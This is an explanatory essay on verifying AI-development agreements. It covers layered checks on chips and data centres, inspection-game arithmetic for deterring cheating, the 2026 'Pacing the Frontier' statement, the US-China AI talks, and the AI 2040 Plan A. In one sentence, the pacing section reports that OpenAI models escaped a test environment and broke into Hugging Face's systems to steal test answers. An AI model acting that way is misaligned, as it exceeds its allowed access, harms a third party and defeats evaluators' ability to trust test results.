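# Defence in depth in AI verification: using several independent checks on states and AI companies

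## What is being checked, and by whom

AI verification means checking whether a government or company that has promised to limit its AI development is keeping that promise. Defence in depth here means using several different checks together, because no single check is reliable enough against a well-funded opponent with a strong reason to cheat.

The verifier is the party that wants to know whether a rule is being followed, and the prover is the party being checked. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both verifier and prover, since each would inspect the other. Under domestic law, the verifier is more likely to be a regulator or an outside auditor, and the prover a company.

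### The actors and the rules

The companies that matter most are the frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They have money and very good engineers, but a company acting alone is still subject to national law. A court can order it to hand over documents, and the police can enter its buildings.

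A state differs from a company as a prover because it runs the courts and the police, holds the customs records, and has an intelligence service with long practice in hiding things. The hardest case is when the two act together. The company builds a data centre, and the government keeps it out of official records, punishes staff who talk, and tells inspectors it is a military site. A whistleblower hotline might be worth very little in that case, even if it works quite well against a company acting alone.

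Some rules could apply to a particular place, such as a requirement that a data centre run only approved models, and a verifier can check these by visiting. A ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computation would cover a whole country, so the verifier would also have to consider sites it doesn't know about. Other rules concern what a company does with a model once it exists. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, and asked Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Safety, security and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) is exempt from the 14-day wait. A blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that the company itself decides which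 work is exempt. The exemption makes verification difficult, because a verifier would need to know what the chips were being used for as well as whether they were in use.

### Chips, data centres and declarations

Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Data and algorithms can be copied in moments, and people carry ideas in their heads, but chips are physical objects. The best ones come from very few factories, cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and are useful for frontier training only in large numbers, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. A verifier can therefore count the chips and look for the buildings that house them.

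Governments already use chips as a point of control. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under US licence is the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Renting complicates verification because a chip's owner, the building that houses it and its user may be in three different countries. A verifier that counted only the chips American firms had sold would also undercount what China has, because China makes its own, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

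How the chips are used matters as much as how many there are. Training produces a model. Thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months, adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. They constantly exchange intermediate results so that their adjustments agree. The first stage, pretraining, is usually the longest and most expensive. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. A small group of chips can answer a question with little data passing to or from the rest of the building.

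Large-scale training therefore tends to produce heavier traffic between groups of chips than running a model does, and a verifier can try to tell the two apart by measuring that traffic. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is harder to distinguish because much of its computing goes to running the model. Traffic measurements also show a finished model doing AI research only as a running model.

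Most verification starts with a declaration, in which the prover reports on its chips, data centres, models or computing work. A declaration might list 50,000 chips of a given type at two sites, with a log of the jobs they ran last month. The verifier wants to know whether the declaration is true and complete. It can test whether the declaration is true by examining the two sites, but it has to search everywhere else to find out whether anything was left out.

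### The families of checks

Chip records track processors from the factory through each sale to the data centre, so a verifier can compare the number made with the number installed. Network and power monitoring measures activity inside a known site. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, and an electricity meter gives a rough idea of how heavily the machines are being used.

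Cryptographic methods let the prover fix a record so that it cannot be altered unnoticed later. The prover can then prove claims about that record. The most ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. That would suit a company whose model weights are its most valuable secret.

The remaining families depend more on people. Audits give outsiders access to a company's documents, systems and staff, and lawmakers have begun to require them by law. Amodei wants to go further and have independent experts work inside the company with the same access as an employee. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes them as embedded assessors. Staff reports, which range from confidential interviews to whistleblowing, are very valuable because someone who works on a secret project knows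 that it exists. Intelligence covers satellite images, intercepted messages and spies. It doesn't need the prover's permission, so it is especially important for finding undeclared sites.

### Layers and holes

A route is a way of breaking a rule without being detected. One route is to run a forbidden model in a declared data centre, and another is to build a hidden data centre. A single check often blocks only one of these. A network tap, for example, cannot monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. A layer is a set of similar checks that together cover every route. One proposal for an international AI agreement has six layers. A prover that gets past one layer still has to get past the next.

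"Defence in depth" began as a military term for placing several lines of defence one behind another instead of relying only on the front line. Nuclear engineers applied it to reactors, where the metal cladding around the fuel, the steel vessel and the containment building all stand between the radioactive material and the public. Computer security specialists use the phrase in much the same way.

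Defence in depth is usually illustrated with an image from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in complicated organisations. In a 2000 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Reason compared each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move about. A hazard that gets through one slice usually hits the next. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up.

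The hospital comparison needs some care because a prover that means to cheat is trying to line up the holes, which nobody in a hospital is normally doing. The prover may also have years to study the slices before it chooses when to cheat.

The value of an extra check depends on how independent it is of the others. Checks are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely, and a verifier can then calculate how much each added check raises the chance of catching a violation. That calculation is unreliable if the checks have a shared cause of failure, which is a single fault, supplier, assumption or act of concealment that defeats several checks at once. In March 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all of the Fukushima nuclear plant's 13 emergency generators by flooding either the generators or the electrical equipment they needed. An AI verifier could make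 a similar mistake by putting a power meter and a network tap in every building on the prover's list. Both checks rely on the list, so both would miss an undeclared building.

In late 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. A Tech Trenches post asks how anyone outside the company would know. No outsider saw the original date, and none will see when training starts. Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share listing and in Amodei's essay, but both documents come from the company, so neither independently confirms the other. The prospectus carries some extra weight because a false statement in it brings legal risk, and for that reason the post accepts that something really was moved. This seems a fair reading, but the only evidence for the dates is still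 Anthropic's word.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 names the day after it came out, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reprints the full text. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

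The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. In an early tally that thezvi reproduced, 546 Anthropic employees had signed, about 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was absent.

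The statement's timing was partly due to OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. But the statement's main argument was about competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained it using a standard problem in game theory. Everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down together, but any company or country that slows alone risks losing the race. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported that companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is really happening and hold all of them to the same rules.

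A verifier would have to measure "pacing", but the term is loose. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says the term could cover many possible policies. It also warns against taking a decision to slow down lightly, given what more advanced AI could bring. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers a working definition: moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. That is more precise, but no instrument measures capability directly, so a verifier would have to test the models or fall back on the amount of computation as a proxy.

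A more awkward objection is that the United States might never feel safe enough to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of the two essays, Amodei argued that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win. Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement. If so, good verification might not settle the matter either, since people who discount the evaluations could also discount readings from a network tap. However, evaluations cover the models China has released, and the worry is largely about what it might be holding back, which inspections and intelligence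 are meant to investigate.

### The US-China talks

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI by late September 2026. They made the arrangement formal when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, with a further exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) takes the November date to be that of the leaders' own next meeting, in Shenzhen. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities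 to non-state groups.

None of this committed either side to a limit. The incident channel had no starting date, and the announcement did not specify what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. Once checks exist, such a channel could help explain a suspicious reading, but it is not itself a check, because each government hears only what the other chooses to send. Trump was also reluctant to give China more access. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he said that the United States would not put on the brakes.

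The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry spoke more generally of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, and named no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more than nuclear weapons, but has equally little detail.

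Nobody could currently verify the Shenzhen understanding. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. A verifier would first need to know what counts as human involvement, such as whether an officer must confirm every strike or can approve a whole operation at once. It would then need a declaration of the weapons and command systems that the rule covers. Even then, verification would be very hard, because an attack that a commander weighed carefully can look identical from outside to one that a commander approved on a machine's advice with little thought. Counting chips would not help, though staff reports and intelligence occasionally might. With a limit on training in large data centres, by contrast, inspectors would at least have buildings to visit and machines to count.

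Trump went a little further on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

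## How extra checks change the decision to cheat

A verifier can deter cheating without making it impossible, as long as the prover expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. How good the checks must be depends on what the prover stands to gain if it succeeds and lose if it is caught.

### The break-even point

Let G be what the prover gains if its violation stays hidden, L what it loses if the verifier catches it, and p the detection probability. A prover that cheats gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it comes out with (1 − p)G − pL. If keeping the rule is worth zero, cheating pays only while (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Rearranging gives the detection probability that deterrence needs:

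p > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reaches the same condition for a state under an arms control treaty. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of G to L affects the answer.

Suppose the gain from cheating, G, is 100 and the loss from getting caught, L, is 300. To deter cheating, the verifier needs a detection probability p above 100/400, or 25%. One check that catches 30% of violations is enough, since a prover that cheats would lose 20 on average (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300). The check deters cheating even though it misses 70% of violations, because the loss from getting caught is three times the gain from cheating.

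A company tempted to train a slightly larger model than the rules allow might face odds like these. A state would put G far higher if it expected to gain lasting power over its rivals from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If G is 10,000 and L stays at 300, the threshold rises to 10,000/10,300, or about 97%, which a single check is very unlikely to reach.

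Several checks together might reach the required probability of detection. If each one independently catches a violation with probability q, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so at least one catches it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With a 30% chance of detection per check, nine checks give 96.0%, just short of the requirement, and ten meet it with 97.2%.

| Independent checks of 30% each | Detection probability | Largest gain deterred if L = 300 | Loss needed to deter G = 10,000 |
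|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 129 | 23,300 |
| 3 | 66% | 575 | 5,220 |
| 5 | 83% | 1,480 | 2,020 |
| 10 | 97% | 10,300 | 291 |

Each new check adds less to p than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points and the tenth only about one. The tenth can still be worth paying for when G is very large, because the prover's expected gain then depends heavily on its chance of escape, and every check cuts that chance by the same 30%. Going from nine checks to ten turns the prover's average gain of 116 from cheating into a loss of 9.

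Multiplying the chances like this is valid only if the checks are independent. The calculation also holds only if the prover cares about nothing but the average outcome, and leaders who think they are about to lose everything may accept worse odds. Deterrence depends on the prover's own estimates of G, L and p, so even a very good secret sensor won't deter a prover who doesn't suspect it exists.

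### An opponent that has to stay hidden

Cryptographers came to a similar idea through a practical problem. They design protocols that let people who distrust each other compute something together without revealing their data. They used to design these protocols for one of two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages, while a malicious one may do anything. Planning for semi-honest opponents gives weak protection, but planning for malicious ones makes the protocols slow and resource-intensive.

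In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) proposed an intermediate kind of adversary, the covert adversary, which will cheat in any way it can, but only if it expects to get away with it. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats, who can't be trusted to behave honestly but can't risk the embarrassment of being caught.

The deterrence factor measures protection as the minimum probability that the honest parties catch an attempt to cheat. In the main protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation. The other party picks all but one at random, opens them to check that they are correct, and uses the one left over. Someone who doctors one of ten copies escapes only if that copy is the one left unopened. Three copies give a deterrence factor of one half and ten give about nine-tenths, provided the designer scales up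 a second safeguard to match. The designer can therefore choose how much deterrence is worth the extra work.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, applies the model to a treaty between hostile states. An attacker that doesn't mind being noticed can try a data centre's defences every day until one fails. Cankaya points out that a prover that wants to stay in the treaty has to go unnoticed every time it cheats, and that the verifier can keep adding checks until cheating isn't worth the risk. Suppose a forbidden training run lasts 60 days and the checks have a 5% chance of catching it on any one day. If each day's chance is independent, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the run before it finishes.

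That is a generous assumption, because a trick that fools a sensor on the first day will probably fool it on the sixtieth. Cankaya concedes that the prover could also build a copy of the monitoring equipment, test attacks on it in secret, and use only the ones that work reliably. Even so, the prover would have to get through all the defences at once. If it switched the monitors off, the verifier would notice the missing records, so it would have to make them produce false records that still looked right under later examination.

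Catching a cheat is more useful if others can see the proof. In Aumann and Lindell's model, the honest party knows that someone cheated but can't convince a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that whoever detects the cheating also gets a certificate to publish. The certificate reveals none of their own data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that public humiliation or legal trouble makes exposure so damaging that even a small chance of detection deters cheating. Governments often have the same difficulty proving a violation, since a state that learns of one from a spy may be unable to show its evidence without losing the spy.

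### Deciding when to inspect

A verifier usually has a limited number of visits, and the prover can count them. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, an American research institute, studied this problem in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). One of his examples was a nuclear test ban under which inspectors could visit the sites of only some of the earth tremors their instruments detected.

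A small example shows why inspections should be timed at random. Suppose inspectors can make one visit in two months. The prover can cheat in either month but not both, and a visit catches cheating only in the month it takes place. If the inspectors always come in the same month, the prover will cheat in the other.

Tossing a coin is better, but it still isn't the inspectors' best option. If they use their only visit in the first month, the prover sees them leave and can then cheat safely. A patient prover would wait a month, then cheat if the visit had happened and behave if it hadn't. It would succeed half the time without risk.

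So the inspectors should come early less often. Suppose the prover gains 1 from a hidden violation and loses 1 from a discovered one. The inspectors' best plan is to visit in the first month with probability one-third and otherwise in the second. A prover that cheats at once then gets 2/3 − 1/3, or one-third on average, and a prover that waits also gets one-third. No other probability would limit the prover to a smaller average gain. If the penalty rises to 3, the probability of an early visit falls to one-fifth, and so does the prover's average gain.

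The formula behind these numbers comes from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which extends Dresher's game to a prover that can cheat several times for different rewards. For example, the prover might steal nuclear material several times, with the last theft completing a bomb. For a given scale of penalties, the best odds depend only on how many visits and periods are left, not on how much the prover has already stolen, which the inspectors wouldn't know.

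Inspectors can do better still by announcing the odds of a visit in advance, but not the dates. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that an inspector can openly commit to a random schedule, while the prover has already promised to obey and can hardly announce that it might not. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the same odds as before, the prover's best reply is to obey as long as any visits remain. After the last visit, the prover is free to cheat, so the inspector should avoid letting it see when the visits have run out. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat this kind of leadership by the inspector as a natural feature of inspection in general.

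The larger the penalty, the less often a verifier needs to inspect. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger gains nothing on average by dodging the fare once the chance of an inspection multiplied by the fine equals the fare, so the right inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, inspectors need to check one passenger in 20. If the fine doubles, they need to check only one in 40. In the same model, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, so a larger fine also reduces dodging.

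The city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, although in the model the fines should exactly cover that cost. Avenhaus suspected that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors and got away before being checked. A state has much better warning, because it issues the inspectors' visas and sees their plane land.

### Whether anyone will impose the penalty

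Munich can collect its fines, but a treaty partner may find it much harder to punish a violation. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in "After Detection, What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Most discussion of arms control at the time was about catching violations. Iklé argued that a government thinking of cheating also considers how the injured side would respond. Even near-certain detection won't stop it if it expects to talk its way out of the response or put up with it. In the 1930s, Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles and did very little about it.

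In the formula, L should be the penalty multiplied by the chance that anyone imposes it. In the first example, the gain was 100 and the penalty was 300. If the prover thinks there is only a one in ten chance that its rival will act, L falls to 30 and the required detection probability rises from 25% to 77%. The verifier then needs five independent checks instead of one, each with a 30% chance of detecting cheating, and it might find it easier to make the threat of a penalty believable.

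One way is for the parties to agree on the response in advance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes defining what counts as a serious breach and setting graduated consequences for it, such as tougher inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. These are mild enough that a government might use them, but they may also be too mild to deter cheating when G is 10,000.

The threat of sabotage is at the other extreme. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction say that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by covertly degrading a training run or, in the worst case, bombing the data centre. They think such projects are so easy to damage that the leading powers are already in this position. Unlike a fine, sabotage can remove the gain from cheating as well as impose a loss. But the saboteur has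 to find the project in time, and a government that fears a wider war may hesitate to strike, which the prover will take into account when deciding whether to cheat.

### Catching it in time

The basic formula assumes that a prover caught cheating gets none of the gain. Aumann and Lindell compare letting a caught cheater keep the gain to a law that lets captured bank robbers keep the money. If the prover keeps G either way, cheating is worthwhile whenever G is greater than pL. In the small example, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 33%. In the large one, no detection probability is high enough, because even if punishment is certain, the loss is 300 and the gain is 10,000.

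The prover can easily keep a trained model, because the weights are a file that it can copy to another site before the inspectors arrive. Daley says that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

Earlier detection can help even when detection is certain in the end. Avenhaus models a site that gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which always finds a violation, and lighter ones in between, which may not. The cheater's gain grows with each day the violation lasts, so the lighter inspections help by shortening it. They are unnecessary if the loss from being caught immediately would exceed the gain from a whole year of cheating. But if a forbidden model takes three months to train, even a perfect annual inspection could come nine months after training has finished.

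How quickly checks need to detect cheating depends on how quickly AI could improve. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes extremely rapid. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an explosion that takes a week, in which noticing a few days late might be fatal. Monthly audits would be nearly useless as warning. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that a company whose auditors had just left would know it had a month until the next audit. Kokotajlo would rather have research data centres publish logs of their activity continuously.

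### Making the prize smaller

Reducing G can also satisfy the inequality, and when G is very large, this may be more practical than adding checks to raise p from 96% to 97%.

The most detailed attempt is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The two countries would stop AI research from accelerating but keep building data centres, so the temptation to break the deal would grow the longer it lasted. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a country a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have so many more chips.

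Forethought quantified this using the AI Futures Project's estimates. Global AI computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year with the initial computing power would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Plan A proposes putting new computing capacity where the rival can destroy it. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada. Bombing a data centre near Washington could start a world war, whereas seizing one in Mongolia might not. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. If the deal collapsed, each side could wreck the other's new machines, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the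 deal. A prover caught halfway through a violation would then have little left to finish it with.

The plan's name for the arrangement, "mutually assured compute destruction", recalls nuclear deterrence, but Forethought argues that the comparison gives reason to doubt that either country would carry out the destruction. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from striking each other would here keep the injured side from punishing a violation. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or leave them intact and race. Destruction would also leave China relatively worse off. In 2040 it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States before the destruction, but only a tenth as much afterwards, when both sides would be using older chips from storage.

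Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be expensive, because if it were cheap, countries would threaten it over tariffs. A government would then use it only against something it feared more than the economic damage, and would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds this unsatisfying because the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before it escalates to destruction. It also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while a dangerous step in AI research might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. In the comments, one of the plan's authors defends leaving the rules loose and says that even loose rules would be a significant improvement on the present situation.

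The objection to the threat seems stronger than the reply when the violation is ambiguous or fast. A government that wasn't sure what it was seeing would have to ruin much of its own economy within days. The provision looks more useful against an open breakdown of the deal, when both sides know it has ended and neither wants the other to keep the extra machines. A less dramatic alternative is not to build the machines. Forethought leans towards starting with a freeze on new computing capacity and allowing slow progress in software, which would leave a cheat with less to exploit. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but notes that an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once it exists.

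A state may also be tempted to run a secret project. Plan A estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres, and that a secret project using the rest would be too slow to overtake the open ones. It puts the chance of success below 10% and concludes that such a project wouldn't be worth trying. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog objects that China could gain just by slowing the United States down, so it could sign the deal, run a secret project and come out ahead even if the project failed. The objection is fair, because a project with a small chance of success can still be worth trying if failure carries no penalty. The formula therefore needs to include the penalty for discovery as well as the chance of success.

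### What a check costs the prover

The analysis so far assumes that the verifier can add any checks it likes. In a treaty, the prover has to agree to them, and even an honest prover has reasons to refuse.

According to Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access a state needs to check whether its rival is complying can also expose weaknesses that would be useful in a war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies can't show compliance from outside and when permitted work goes on in the same building as forbidden work. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, but a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets.

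AI data centres fall somewhere between the two. They are easy to find, but one cluster of chips might serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking whether a training run was within the limit could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

This limits how many checks a verifier can add. Suppose an honest state values the agreement at 50, and each check exposes secrets worth 8 to it. It will accept six checks, which leave it 2 better off, and refuse a seventh. It would therefore refuse the ten checks needed in the earlier example, even though it has no intention of cheating. A verifier in that position would do better to look for checks that reveal fewer secrets than for checks that catch more cheating.

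In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. They think better tools can ease it, especially tools that let a verifier check a computation without seeing the data. Daley is less confident, because better analysis also lets a rival work out more from the same harmless-looking readings, perhaps years after collecting them. The inspected state may then release less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. A technical improvement could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

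Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes almost all frontier research public, so inspectors have few research secrets left to steal. But this would also give China access to American methods. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features that would attract China are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington.

### Three inspections or seven

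Governments have argued before about how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three visits a year, and the United States was asking for seven.

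Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept and how much spying it should risk. Daley, who retells the dispute as a warning for AI, stresses that neither came from a technical expert. The negotiators also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never resolved these differences. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which most needed inspection.

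The inequality can show what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments left 50 unexplained tremors in a year and the inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give a 6% chance of examining any particular tremor, and seven would give 14%. If a visit always exposed a test, three visits would deter a single secret test only if the harm to the Soviet Union from being caught was at least about 16 times the benefit of the test. With seven visits, it would need to be about six times the benefit. The actual ratio depended on how much a few secret tests would have helped the Soviet weapons programme and how much the Soviet leaders cared about exposure, which seismologists could not determine.

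Technical uncertainty also let each side argue for what it already wanted. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the tremor, but how well this would work depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces it left. Opponents of a test ban assumed that muffling would work well and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying, and someone who wants no agreement can always describe another way to cheat. Supporters emphasised how hard muffling would be and what would happen to a state caught doing it. Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training, about how large a hidden training run the checks must be able to find and how soon.

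### Whether states go on wanting the deal

Checks can make a state keep an agreement that it might otherwise break in secret, but a common objection is that they can't make it want the agreement. Friedman raises this objection to Plan A, arguing that monitoring may reveal a violation but gives a state no reason to keep accepting its obligations as its leaders, technology and relative strength change. Friedman notes that Plan A itself puts the chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years at roughly 48%.

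As early as 1963, Harvey Averch of RAND argued in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control* that the Soviet Union might use some kinds of agreement to pursue superiority while obeying every term under adequate inspection. Even perfect verification would not have protected against this, because there would have been no violation to find.

The formula can be adjusted to account for this objection. It counted honest compliance as worth zero, but a state may value an agreement more or less than that. If the value is V, cheating is worthwhile only while (1 − p)G − pL is greater than V, and the detection probability needed to deter it becomes (G − V)/(G + L). In the small example, a 12.5% chance of detection is enough to deter a state that values the agreement at 50. If the state values it at −50, the figure rises to 37.5%. A state that finds the agreement a burden can also give notice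 and leave instead of cheating, which inspectors can't prevent.

But V itself depends partly on verification, because a limit on AI is worth much more to a government that can see its rival keeping the limit too. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, the same problem that Axios saw among the AI companies. They give an example from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of deals that governments could realistically consider and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

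This answers the objection for states that would like a limit but hold back because they distrust each other. It doesn't help when one state expects to win the race. Daley accepts that verification can't create a common interest where none exists, and that a leading state that expects a lasting advantage would have little reason to join. Trump's remark about not opening up when you're leading suggests how such a state might justify staying out. Friedman criticises Plan A but supports research on verification, and would start with narrower measures that governments could reverse if they went badly, such as advance notifications and limited access to declared civilian data centres.

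Technical work for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began before the politics was ready. An international body called the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions, and the treaty's negotiators later built on them. Daley recommends similar early work for AI, but in short cycles of testing and revision, because AI is moving too quickly to allow another twenty years.

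## Why separately built checks can fail together

Ten checks that each catch 30% of violations will together catch 97%, but only if their failures are unrelated. An obvious way to arrange this is to have separate teams build the checks without talking to each other. Software engineers tried this decades before anyone proposed verifying an AI agreement, and their results show how much it can achieve.

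### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any given two will fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310's flap controls and some Swedish railway signals each ran on a pair of separately written programs.

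Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such failures are independent. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write programs that would read radar reflections and decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from a specification already used in an earlier experiment and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

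Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of real use. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests. Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 127 times, given how often each program failed. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, when the expected number would have been less than one. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

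The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so cheating among classmates can't explain them. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program written in Irvine failed on all of the same inputs.

The mistakes were ordinary. To find out whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they make at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at one end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but is unreliable on a computer that rounds its numbers. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly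 similar.

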